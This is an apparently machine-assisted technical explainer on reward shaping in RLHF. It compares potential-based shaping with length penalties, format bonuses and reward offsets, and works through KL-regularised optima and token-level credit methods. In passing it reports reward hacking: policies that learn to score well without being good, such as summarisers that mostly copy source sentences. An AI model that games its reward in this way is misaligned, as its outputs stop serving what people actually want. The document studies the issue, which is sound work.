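# Potential-based reward shaping compared with length penalties, format bonuses and reward offsets in RLHF

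## How language models are trained on rewards, and what can be added to the reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare texts written by a language model, and a second network learns to predict their preferences. Training then makes the language model more likely to write text that this network scores highly, and this score is called the reward. A closely related method, common in training models to reason about mathematics and code, replaces the learned score with an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

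With either method, developers often adjust the reward. They take points off for length, give points for a required layout or language, assign a fixed score to unfinished answers, or shift and rescale the score. These adjustments are known as reward shaping. According to a 1999 theorem, one family of them, potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged. Whether the other common adjustments also leave it unchanged depends on the details of training.

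### Text generation as a decision process

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and samples the next token from those probabilities. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a Markov decision process, the standard formal model of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus all tokens so far. An action is choosing the next token, which is then appended to form the new state. An episode starts from a prompt in a dataset and ends at a special end-of-text token, after which no reward follows. In practice it can also end at a length limit, because developers cap generation to save computing time.

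The policy is the rule for choosing the next token. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities the policy assigns to the tokens in y.

A reward model scores finished responses, so the reward usually arrives once, at the last token. Training can therefore be described more simply at the response level than token by token, with the prompt as the only state and the whole response as a single action. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) sets out both views, and researchers switch between them freely. The response-level view is enough to work out which responses the training objective favours. Potential-based shaping needs the token-level view because it assigns a number to every partly written response.

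Reinforcement learning normally multiplies later rewards by powers of a discount factor γ below 1, but for language models γ is almost always 1. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward applies to the whole response, and there is no principled reason to give some of its tokens less credit than others. A discount would also act as a length penalty. With γ = 0.999 and a single reward at the end, a 1,000-token response would keep only about 37% of its score. Lambert expects that discounting may matter again for models that act over many separate steps, such as tool calls and web browsing.

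### Where the reward comes from

An early and influential version of RLHF for language models came from OpenAI. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed labelers four continuations of a text and asked for the best one. They then trained a reward model r so that its scores predicted the choices, with the probability of choosing continuation b given by

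$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

Later work mostly applies the same formula to pairs of responses instead of sets of four. A constant added to all the scores for one prompt cancels out of the fraction, so the labelers' choices don't determine where zero lies. Ziegler and colleagues fixed the level and scale by convention, normalising the scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on text from the original model.

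A reward model only approximates what people want. In the same experiments, the models trained on 60,000 human labels to summarise texts learned mostly to copy. They copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. The labelers were told to penalise inaccuracy but were not told to penalise copying, and some may have used copying as a quick test of accuracy. Such gaps between the reward and what people want are one reason to add other terms to the reward.

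In reasoning training, the reward often comes from a rule. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero on mathematics, coding and logic problems. A program compared the model's final answer, which had to appear in a fixed place such as a box, with the known solution. For code, it ran test cases. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models here because long training against them tends to end in reward hacking, where the policy finds responses that score well without being good. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

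### The KL penalty and the optimum it produces

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if training maximised only expected reward, the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, or divide it among the top responses if several tie. This would happen even with a perfect reward, so improving the reward model would not prevent it.

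The usual remedy is a cost for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, typically the model as it stood before this stage of training. The cost is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, times a coefficient β. For one prompt the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

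Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty to keep the output varied, to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable, and, in their style tasks, to keep the writing coherent while the labelers judged only style. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the objective is the same whether the reward r comes from a learned model or a correctness check.

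The policy that maximises J has an exact formula, and a short derivation, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) writes out in full, proves it. Define a candidate

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Put this into J and the reference policy drops out:

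$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first part does not depend on π. The divergence in the second part is never negative and equals zero only when π = π*. So the KL-regularised optimum is π*, the reference policy reweighted by exp(reward/β).

For two responses A and B the normaliser cancels, and what remains is a rule for the odds between them:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\;e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

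Only differences in reward matter, and their effect depends on their size relative to β. An added term that gives response A 0.01 more than response B multiplies the odds of A over B by about 1.1 when β is 0.1, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.001.

### PPO and GRPO

Nobody can compute π* directly for a real model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so training approaches it by trial and error. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm Ziegler and colleagues used, the current policy writes a batch of responses and the reward model scores them. Each token then receives an advantage, which determines how strongly training should raise or lower its probability. PPO calculates the advantage as the reward that followed the token minus a forecast of that reward by another network, the value function. The update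 raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set fraction in the direction its advantage favours.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the value function. The policy writes a group of G responses to the same prompt, and the group supplies the yardstick:

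$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of response i gets the same advantage. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses per question for R1. If 4 of the 16 are right and the reward is 1 or 0, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation is optional. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a GRPO recipe that only subtracts the mean. Dividing can also change how strongly a length term acts.

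Training recipes differ widely in how strongly they penalize KL divergence. DeepSeek set the KL coefficient β to 0.001 for R1 and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. By V3.2, it had found that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists a KL coefficient of 0.

### The terms that developers add

Four kinds of addition recur in published recipes.

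- A length penalty lowers the reward of a response as its number of tokens grows. DeepSeek-V3.2's reward for reasoning and agent tasks includes one.
- A format or language bonus rewards a surface feature whatever the quality of the answer. DeepSeek gave R1-Zero's format reward, for putting the reasoning between designated tags, the same weight as correctness, and later added the share of words in the target language to R1's reward.
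- A fixed score for unfinished answers replaces the ordinary reward when a response fails to end properly. Ziegler and colleagues gave −1 to any story continuation without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24. Lambert recommends a penalty for cut-off responses because reward models score them unpredictably.
- An offset or rescaling shifts the reward model's scores or stretches them, as in Ziegler and colleagues' normalisation.

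Some length and format terms are gated, which means they apply only to correct responses or multiply the task reward. *FrogNano* (2026) describes a gated length penalty used to train a small coding agent. A run that completes its task within N tokens earns a reward of 1. A longer successful run of n tokens earns 1 − α ln(n/N), where α sets the strength of the penalty. A failed run earns 0 whatever its length.

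### What an added term can change

In this example, a prompt has only two possible responses. Response A has 400 tokens and a reward model score of 1.0. Response B has 100 tokens and a score of 0.8. The reference policy assigns them equal probability, and β is 0.1.

| Reward | A | B | Higher reward | Probability of A at the KL-regularised optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 1.0 | 0.8 | A | 88% |
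| Score plus 5 | 6.0 | 5.8 | A | 88% |
| Score doubled | 2.0 | 1.6 | A | 98% |
| Minus 0.0005 per token | 0.8 | 0.75 | A | 62% |
| Minus 0.001 per token | 0.6 | 0.7 | B | 27% |

The basic question about any added term is whether it changes which response wins or only how soon training finds that response. As the table suggests, "wins" can mean two things.

One is the unregularised optimum, the policy that maximises reward with no KL penalty. It depends only on which response has the highest reward, so the smaller length penalty doesn't change it and the larger one moves it to B. When responses tie for the highest reward, a small change to the reward can change the optimum. For example, if the reward is 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one, all right answers tie, and even a tiny length penalty leaves only the shortest of them optimal.

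The KL-regularised optimum depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as the scores' order. Doubling both scores keeps the ranking the same but raises A's probability from 88% to 98%, as halving β would. The smaller length penalty, which is harmless by the first standard, lowers A's probability by 26 percentage points. Adding 5 to both scores changes neither optimum. If the reference policy had favoured B nine to one, B would have been the more likely response, at 55%, even with no term added to the reward.

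The policy that training reaches in the time available may be neither optimum. Ziegler and colleagues measured the shortfall for a small model trained on a known reward, a classifier's score for how positive a text was. They estimated the KL-regularised optimum by sampling many continuations from the original model and reweighting them by exp(reward/β). After 2 million training samples, the number used in their main experiments, the policy was still well short of the estimate, but longer training closed most of the gap. Training on a learned copy of this reward sometimes made faster early progress on the true reward than training on the true reward itself. A change to the reward can therefore affect how quickly the policy improves, separately from any effect on which policy is optimal.

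R1's changing reference policy also makes it less clear which policy training converges to. If each 400-step stage reached its own KL-regularised optimum, k stages would reweight the original model's output probabilities by exp(k × reward/β). The penalty would then limit how fast the policy moves away from the original model, but not how far it eventually moves.

Experiments observe only the trained policy, which makes it hard to tell why a length penalty had the effect it did. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports a run with a penalty that began at 8,000 tokens of reasoning and grew until it cut the reward to zero at 16,000. Accuracy on the test, CL-bench, fell from 24.6 to 20.91, and the median reasoning trace shrank to 4,012 tokens, about half the length at which the penalty starts. The paper attributes the drop in accuracy to the penalty discouraging the many steps of reasoning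 that some tasks need, which would be a change in what the objective favours. But the policy may equally have learned early in training that short reasoning was safe and stopped trying longer solutions that would still have been rewarded. The accuracy figures fit both explanations equally well.

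## Which reward changes leave the best policy unchanged

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) provides the standard warning about reward shaping. It describes training an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and then ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalised for riding away. It rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because it received the bonus on one part of each lap and no penalty on the rest.

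Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of positions with a goal at one end. Every move earns −1, except the last move into the goal, which earns 100. If a designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, one move forward and one move back earn (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1 in total, so an agent that moves back and forth forever earns more than one that finishes. Subtracting 3 for every move away from the goal fixes this, because the round trip then earns −2, as it did without the bonus.

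### The 1999 theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. Assign a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, and add

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The policies that were optimal before the addition are still optimal after it, and no others become optimal. (The objective here is plain expected reward, with no KL penalty.) In Klassen's example the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9 and there is no discounting, so a step forward gains 3 and a step back loses 3.

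The proof is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. For an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the added terms come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\left(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right)=\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential between the first and the last cancels, because it is added when the agent arrives in that state and subtracted when it leaves, with the same power of γ both times. When the episode never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, γ^NΦ(s_N) goes to zero as N grows. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so the agent's actions can't change it.

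Shaping therefore lowers the expected return of every policy by the same amount. This preserves the full ranking of policies and the differences in return between them, so a policy that falls 0.1 short of the best one still falls 0.1 short after shaping. This matters in practice because training rarely reaches the optimum.

Klassen also gives the original proof, which works one state at a time. Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Shaping changes this value to Q(s,a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, the best action stays the best.

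The theorem allows any potential, but some speed up learning more than others. Ng and colleagues suggested approximating V\*(s), the return an optimal policy would earn from state s. If Φ equals V\* exactly, the expected shaped reward per step is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other, so the agent no longer has to wait to find out whether a move was good. Training would be unnecessary if V\* were already known, so in practice the potential is a rough guess. For a grid world in which each step gives a reward of −1 and an attempted move succeeds 80% of the time, their guess was minus the number of squares to the goal divided by 0.8.

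### What the converse does and doesn't rule out

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any addition other than a difference of potentials may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". For each such addition, there is some environment and task reward for which it changes the best policy, but it may still do no harm in the task at hand.

The original converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about the environment, so any action might lead from any state to any other. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) showed that the converse can still hold when the designer knows that some transitions are impossible, such as an agent on a grid jumping between distant squares. Bounded potentials remain the only additions that are safe for every task reward and every environment consistent with that knowledge, provided the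 environment could let the agent choose which of the possible next states it reaches.

In text generation, the designer knows the environment completely, because choosing a token appends that token. The converse still holds because the task reward can vary. Suppose an addition to the reward adds more in total to response B than to response A for the same prompt. If the task reward scores A above B by less than this difference, and every other response far below both, the addition changes the best response from A to B. An addition therefore leaves the best policy unchanged for every possible task reward only if it adds the same total to all responses to a prompt.

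The requirement is looser for one known task reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) identified exactly which reward changes preserve the set of optimal policies in a given environment. A designer can change the rewards of inferior actions freely as long as those actions stay inferior. For whole responses, this means that all the best responses must receive the same addition, and every other response must still have a lower total reward.

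In the earlier example, response A had 400 tokens and a score of 1.0, while response B had 100 tokens and a score of 0.8. A penalty of α per token lowers A's reward by 300α more than B's, so A remains the unregularised optimum as long as 300α is less than 0.2, or α is below about 0.00067. Developers can't rely on this in practice because nobody knows the gap between the best response and the shorter ones on every prompt.

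### The potential must be zero where an episode ends

After terms in the sum cancel, γ^NΦ(s_N) remains, and it vanishes only in episodes that never end. In an episode that ends, it depends on the final state, which the agent's actions influence.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second. But with shaping in the form that the 1999 theorem prescribes, the reward for entering the first becomes 1000γ and the reward for entering the second becomes 100 + 10γ, so the first has the higher reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

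Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero at whatever state the episode ends in, even if a time limit cuts the episode short. If the same state occurs in the middle of another episode, it can keep its ordinary potential there. Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the shaping term on the last step instead, but the 2017 paper explains that this fails because the same imbalance can arise between the states just before the two endings. Klassen's row of positions has a potential of 9 at the goal and no shaping on the last step, but this is harmless because every episode ends at that goal.

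The effect of a fixed penalty per step depends on whether the agent can end the episode. Suppose the penalty is α, the task never ends and γ is below 1. If every state has the same potential, Φ = α/(1 − γ), then γΦ − Φ = −α, so the penalty is potential-based shaping and leaves the best policy unchanged. If the agent can end the episode, the same penalty rewards it for stopping early, because the potential is still α/(1 − γ) at the end, when it should be zero.

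Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, consider tasks that give no reward until the agent reaches a goal. If the potential must be zero at the end of an episode, all episodes that miss the goal have the same shaped return, however close they came, so the agent cannot learn its distance from the goal from returns alone. Cipollone and colleagues therefore leave the final potentials non-zero and train two learners. One learns from the shaped reward and chooses the actions. The other learns from the same experience with the original reward, and they keep only its policy. They proved that the second learner still converges to the original optimum if its algorithm is off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions that another policy chose. PPO and GRPO learn mainly from responses that the current policy has just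 written, so they cannot use this method in this simple form.

### Potentials that change during training, and potentials as starting guesses

The 1999 proof assumes a fixed potential, but designers often compute potentials from something that is still learning. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee still holds, even if the potential never converges, as long as each state's potential is the one that applied when the agent visited it. The added term becomes γΦ(s′,t′) − Φ(s,t), where t and t′ are the times of arrival in the two states. The potential added when the agent arrives in a state is subtracted when it leaves, so the sum cancels as before. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated the result with potentials drawn at random throughout training. Recomputing Φ(s) with a newer version before subtracting it would break the cancellation. This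 is easy to avoid in language-model training by scoring the whole response with a single frozen copy of the potential.

If shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, it can only help by making the agent learn faster. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two agents that use Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects an entry after each step. One agent receives shaping rewards, while the other receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to every table entry for state s. Given the same experiences, both agents make the same corrections throughout training. If their choices depend only on differences between Q-values in a state, as they do under nearly all standard rules, they also choose actions with the same probabilities, so a fixed potential acts only as an initial estimate of the Q-values.

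A bad guess at the starting values can slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks in which an agent has to find a goal. If the starting values are too low, the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, it grows only polynomially. The 1999 theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but it guarantees nothing about learning speed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) still describes the question of when shaping makes a task easier as the less developed half of the theory. Devlin and Kudenko showed that the equivalence with starting values fails if the potential changes during training, because values set at the start can't account for later changes.

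### What the theorem means for text

With the usual discount factor of 1 and a potential of zero once the response has ended, the shaping terms for any response to a prompt x add up to

$$0 - \Phi(x) = -\Phi(x)$$

Potential-based shaping changes the total reward of every response to a given prompt by the same amount, whatever the response's length or content. This requires the potential to be zero when a response ends, including when it reaches the length limit. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that if training treats a whole response as one action, potential-based shaping reduces to this shift, which depends only on the prompt.

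Under GRPO, shaping of this kind has no effect at all when training uses each response's total reward. All 16 responses in a group shift by the same amount, the group mean shifts with them, and every advantage stays the same. PPO, which works token by token, leaves more room. Its advantages are built from one-step errors, each comparing the value function's forecast V before a token with the reward and forecast after it. With shaping and no discount, the error is

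$$r + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + V(s') - V(s)$$

which is the error an unshaped learner would compute if its forecast were V + Φ. As in Wiewiora's result, the potential works as a head start for the value function. Any gain from potentials designed for language models has to come through some such token-level route.

The terminal condition also matters more for text than for a bicycle. A bicycle can return to a place it has already visited, but a partly written response only grows, and exactly one sequence of tokens leads to it. If Φ(s) is the total of any per-token additions for the tokens in s, then Φ(s′) − Φ(s) is the addition for the latest token. So with a discount of 1, every per-token reward in text is a difference of potentials, and whether it is safe depends on whether the potential returns to zero at the end.

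Jenner and colleagues describe the same problem with an agent that starts at 0 on the number line and must move one step further from 0 each time. Only one path connects any two positions, so all paths between them trivially earn the same reward. But going up forever may earn far more than going down forever, so adding such a reward can change the best policy.

The guarantee also holds only relative to the reward that the designer started with. Bahrpeyma distinguishes adding a term to a task reward from replacing the task reward, and counts RLHF with a retrained reward model as replacement. In that case, invariance with respect to the original task is meaningless unless some explicit construction links the two rewards. Exactly potential-based shaping would preserve the policies that maximize the reward model's score, including any that do so only because the reward model makes mistakes.

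### A length penalty is a potential without the refund

A cost of α per token has the potential

$$\Phi(s) = -\alpha \times (\text{tokens written so far})$$

Each new token lowers this potential by α, so the shaping term for that token is −α, exactly the length penalty. Before the first token the potential is 0. After a response y of |y| tokens, it is −α|y|, and the terms add up to

$$-\alpha|y| - 0 = -\alpha|y|$$

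The length penalty has the potential-based form at every step. It can change the best policy only because the finished response has a potential of −α|y|, while the theorem requires a terminal potential of zero. To meet that requirement, the developer would have to add α|y| back to the reward when the response ends.

In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.001 per token that was never returned made B score higher than A. If the potential is set to zero at the end, B loses 0.099 over its first 99 tokens and regains it with the 100th. A loses 0.399 and regains it with its last token. The totals are again 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B, so A scores higher.

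With the refund, the penalty no longer favours short responses. A developer who wants a shorter optimum therefore has to break the terminal condition, and the useful question about a length penalty is whether it moves the optimum by the right amount. The refund must also match each response's own length. Giving every response the same refund of 500α changes the penalty from α|y| to α(|y| − 500), so a 500-token response has no penalty and shorter ones get a bonus. This leaves the optimum where the original penalty put it, with or without a KL penalty, because it is a prompt-only shift.

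A format bonus fails in the same way. Suppose a response earns b for putting its reasoning between the right tags. The matching potential is b whenever the text so far meets this requirement and 0 otherwise, so a compliant response ends with a potential of b. Setting that final potential to zero means taking b back at the last token, so the format earns nothing overall.

A cruder format bonus, given each time a tag appears, is more like the bicycle example, in which the agent rode in circles to collect reward. The model can't return to an earlier state, but it can repeat the tag to get the bonus again. If the potential depends only on whether the text currently meets the format requirement, repeating the tag adds no reward. This prevents the loop, but the bonus b for ending with text that meets the requirement still changes the total reward.

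### Soft-optimal policies and the KL penalty

The results so far cover policies that maximise reward alone. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy instead spreads its probability over many responses according to their rewards. Skalse and colleagues analysed two policies of this type. A Boltzmann-rational policy chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its advantage. A maximum causal entropy policy maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices.

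For both, Skalse and colleagues found that only two kinds of reward change, alone or combined, leave the policy the same. The first is potential-based shaping with zero potential in terminal states, and the second is moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. Appending a token has only one outcome, so the second kind cannot change the reward for plain text. It can when the score is random. For example, a checker that gives a certain response a reward of 1 60% of the time, and 0 otherwise, produces the same optimum as one that always gives it 0.6.

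This list leaves out multiplying the reward by a positive number because that can change a soft-optimal policy, as in the earlier example with doubled scores. Ng and colleagues counted it as harmless, along with potential-based shaping, and it is harmless for a policy that only maximises reward.

The KL-regularised objective is closely related to the entropy version. The KL penalty can be split into two parts:

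$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right] = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\right] + \beta H(\pi)$$

where H is the entropy. Training with a KL penalty is thus the same as adding β log π_ref to the reward and then giving an entropy bonus. An extra term in the reward enters both problems in the same way, and the same invariances should hold.

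The closed form of the KL-regularised optimum confirms this directly for text. Let π\* be the optimum for a reward r, and add a term g(x,y). The new optimum is proportional to π_ref exp((r + g)/β), which is π\* times exp(g/β), apart from a factor that depends only on the prompt. After normalising,

$$\pi^*_g(y|x) = \pi^*(y|x)\;\frac{e^{g(x,y)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*}\left[e^{g(x,y')/\beta}\right]}$$

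The two policies agree only if the fraction equals 1 for every response with non-zero probability under π\*. The denominator is the same for all responses to a prompt, so g must be the same for all those with non-zero probability under π\*. These are exactly the responses with non-zero probability under the reference policy. An added term therefore leaves the KL-regularised optimum unchanged if and only if, for each prompt, it is constant across the responses that the reference policy can produce.

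With the KL penalty, an addition that differs between responses to the same prompt changes the best policy even if it is too small to change which response scores highest. Without the penalty, such a small addition would be harmless. In the example, any α above zero multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(−300α/β), which is below 1. The only exception is an addition that is the same for every response the reference policy can write. For example, if the reference policy always produced the required tags, a bonus for those tags would be a constant and have no effect. A language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so strictly speaking nearly any difference in g changes the best policy, although the effect may be negligible if the difference is only on responses of negligible probability.

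Preference data does not determine the zero point of a reward model's scores for each prompt. Moving the zero point shifts the reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt, so it does not change the best policy.

### Four kinds of change compared

The table applies these results to four common changes, assuming the reward arrives once per response. Here b(x) is any amount that depends only on the prompt, c is a positive constant, and f is a strictly increasing function.

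| Change to the reward r | Unregularised optimum | KL-regularised optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only shift: r + b(x) | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Positive rescaling: c·r | Unchanged | Changes as if β had become β/c |
| Increasing transformation: f(r) | Unchanged if rewards are deterministic and the policy is unrestricted; otherwise it can change | Changes unless f adds the same amount to every reward that responses to the prompt can receive |
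| Response-dependent addition: r + g(x,y) | Changes only if the set of highest-scoring responses changes | Changes unless g is constant across the responses the reference policy can produce |

Two entries in the KL column are marked "changes", but rescaling or transforming the rewards makes no difference for a prompt whose responses all have equal rewards.

Of the four changes, only the prompt-only shift is safe under both standards without conditions. It adds the same amount to the objective whatever the policy does, so it also preserves the ranking of the policies a limited network can represent, even if the true optimum isn't among them.

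Multiplying the reward by c has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by c, because the exponent in the closed form becomes c·r/β, which equals r/(β/c). Multiplying β by c as well leaves the best policy unchanged.

An increasing transformation of the reward can change which policy is best, though it may look safe to the many developers who think of a reward model's score as a ranking. It keeps individual rewards in the same order, but training maximises average reward, and an increasing function can reverse the order of two averages. Suppose response A always earns 0.6, while response B earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so A is better than B, which averages 0.5. Squaring the rewards keeps 0, 0.6 and 1 in order, but A now earns 0.36 while B still averages 0.5, so B becomes the better response. Rewards can be random in this way when the grader is a language model that samples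 its verdicts, or when an agent acts in an environment that doesn't always respond in the same way.

The same arithmetic applies to a policy that can't treat each prompt separately. A network uses the same weights for all prompts, so what it learns on one tends to carry over to others. Suppose one writing style scores 0.6 on both of two prompts, and another scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. If the network has to use a single style, the first is better, with a total of 1.2 against 1. After squaring, the second is better, with a total of 1 against 0.72. An unrestricted policy would use the best style for each prompt, so squaring would make no difference to it. Skalse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for rewards that arrive at every step. They find that transforming each reward with an increasing function doesn't preserve optimal policies in general, because the function acts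 on the separate rewards and the agent maximises their sum.

Right-or-wrong rewards are an exception because they take only two values. Any increasing function of them just rescales them and adds a constant, which can't reverse the order of two averages. The unregularised optimum therefore stays the same, even with random rewards or a restricted network. The KL-regularised optimum still depends on the distance between the two values. Scoring right and wrong answers as 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 doubles that distance, which has the same effect on the optimum as halving β.

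## Potential-based rewards built for language models

A reward model gives a single score at the end of a response, which may be hundreds of tokens long. Several methods distribute that score across the tokens in an attempt to speed up training, and rely on the 1999 theorem to keep the optimal policy unchanged.

### Token rewards that fit the same preferences

When people compare whole responses, their choices don't show which tokens deserve the credit. Rafailov and colleagues formalised this ambiguity by calling two token-level rewards equivalent if they differ by Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) for some potential Φ. They proved that equivalent rewards predict the same human preferences and have the same KL-regularised optimal policy.

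The preference formula depends only on the difference between two responses' total rewards, so their shared shift of −Φ(x) cancels, as it does in the KL-regularised optimum. This requires the potential to be zero at the end of every response. Otherwise all token-level rewards would count as equivalent, because in undiscounted text any two of them differ by some potential. The theorem ensures this by setting the value of every finished response to zero.

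Each family of equivalent rewards contains one that assigns β log(π\*/π_ref) to each token, where π\* is the optimal policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, learns a reward of this form. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and inserted two errors, a salary of 250k instead of 38k and a management position instead of an entry-level one. The rewards from a DPO-trained model changed mostly at the wrong words and barely elsewhere. The researchers present this as a qualitative illustration and don't measure how often it happens.

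Comparisons of whole responses therefore leave a designer free to choose how to divide the credit among tokens.

### Attention-based credit

In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) divide the reward model's final score r among the response's tokens, using attention weights that the model already computes. When a transformer scores a response, its last layer combines information from all the tokens, and the attention weights determine how much each token contributes. Chan and colleagues average these weights over the layer's attention heads and rescale them so that the weights α₁, …, α_T on the response's T tokens add up to 1. Token t then earns α_t·r. In a response that scores 0.8, a token with a weight of 0.1 earns 0.08.

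They argue that this preserves the optimum because α_t·r is the change in a potential,

$$\Phi(s_t) = r\sum_{i\le t}\alpha_i$$

The argument has two gaps. Φ should depend only on the text so far, but r and the weights both come from the finished response. Φ should also be zero at the end, but it equals r. If the token rewards are added to the original score, as in the paper's first formula, the total reward for every response is 2r, which changes the KL-regularised optimum.

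The experiments avoid the second gap by assigning part of the score token by token and the rest at the end, so that each response's total is still r. Every policy therefore keeps its expected reward, and both optima are unchanged. This argument does not depend on a potential. Without discounting, it applies to any way of dividing the score, including equal shares for all tokens.

Chan and colleagues trained models with PPO on three tasks and compared three ways of assigning the same score: all at the end, split equally across tokens, or split across tokens according to attention. The KL penalty and other settings were the same for all three methods. The table shows the average reward over the course of training, so a method can do well by learning faster, by reaching a higher final reward, or both.

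| Task | Paid at the end | Equal shares | By attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews (GPT-2) | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts (6 billion parameters) | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Single-turn dialogue (7 billion parameters) | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On film reviews, attention-based credit matched the best reward of ordinary training in fewer than half the steps, averaged over ten runs, and finished with a higher reward. In dialogue, splitting the reward equally among tokens produced 0.66 of the 0.77 gain, although equal shares carry no information about which tokens matter. A judge model preferred the attention-trained dialogue model's answers to the ordinarily trained model's 69% of the time.

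The clearest difference was in stability. Chan and colleagues varied the length of the film reviews from 20–30 tokens to 140–160. As the reviews grew longer, more of the runs that gave the score at the end collapsed, while runs that spread it in either way stayed stable. The runs that didn't collapse did about as well as those on short reviews. Chan and colleagues did little tuning, so better settings might have prevented some of the collapses. In the dialogue task, they found that PPO's value function had a much lower error with attention-based credit, which suggests how spreading the reward helps.

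### Credit from changes in the score

Attention weights can't be negative, so a bad phrase in a high-scoring response still earns a positive reward. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RED*, avoid this by running the reward model on the response after every token and paying each token the change in the score. If the prompt alone scores 0.2, and the score rises to 0.6 after the first token and falls to 0.5 after the second and last, the tokens earn 0.4 and −0.1. The intermediate scores cancel, leaving a total of

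$$r(x,y) - r(x)$$

where r(x) is the score of the prompt alone. This is a prompt-only shift of the original reward. RED meets the theorem's conditions more cleanly than attention-based credit does. Its potential is a frozen model's score for the text so far, and setting that potential to zero at the end produces exactly these token rewards.

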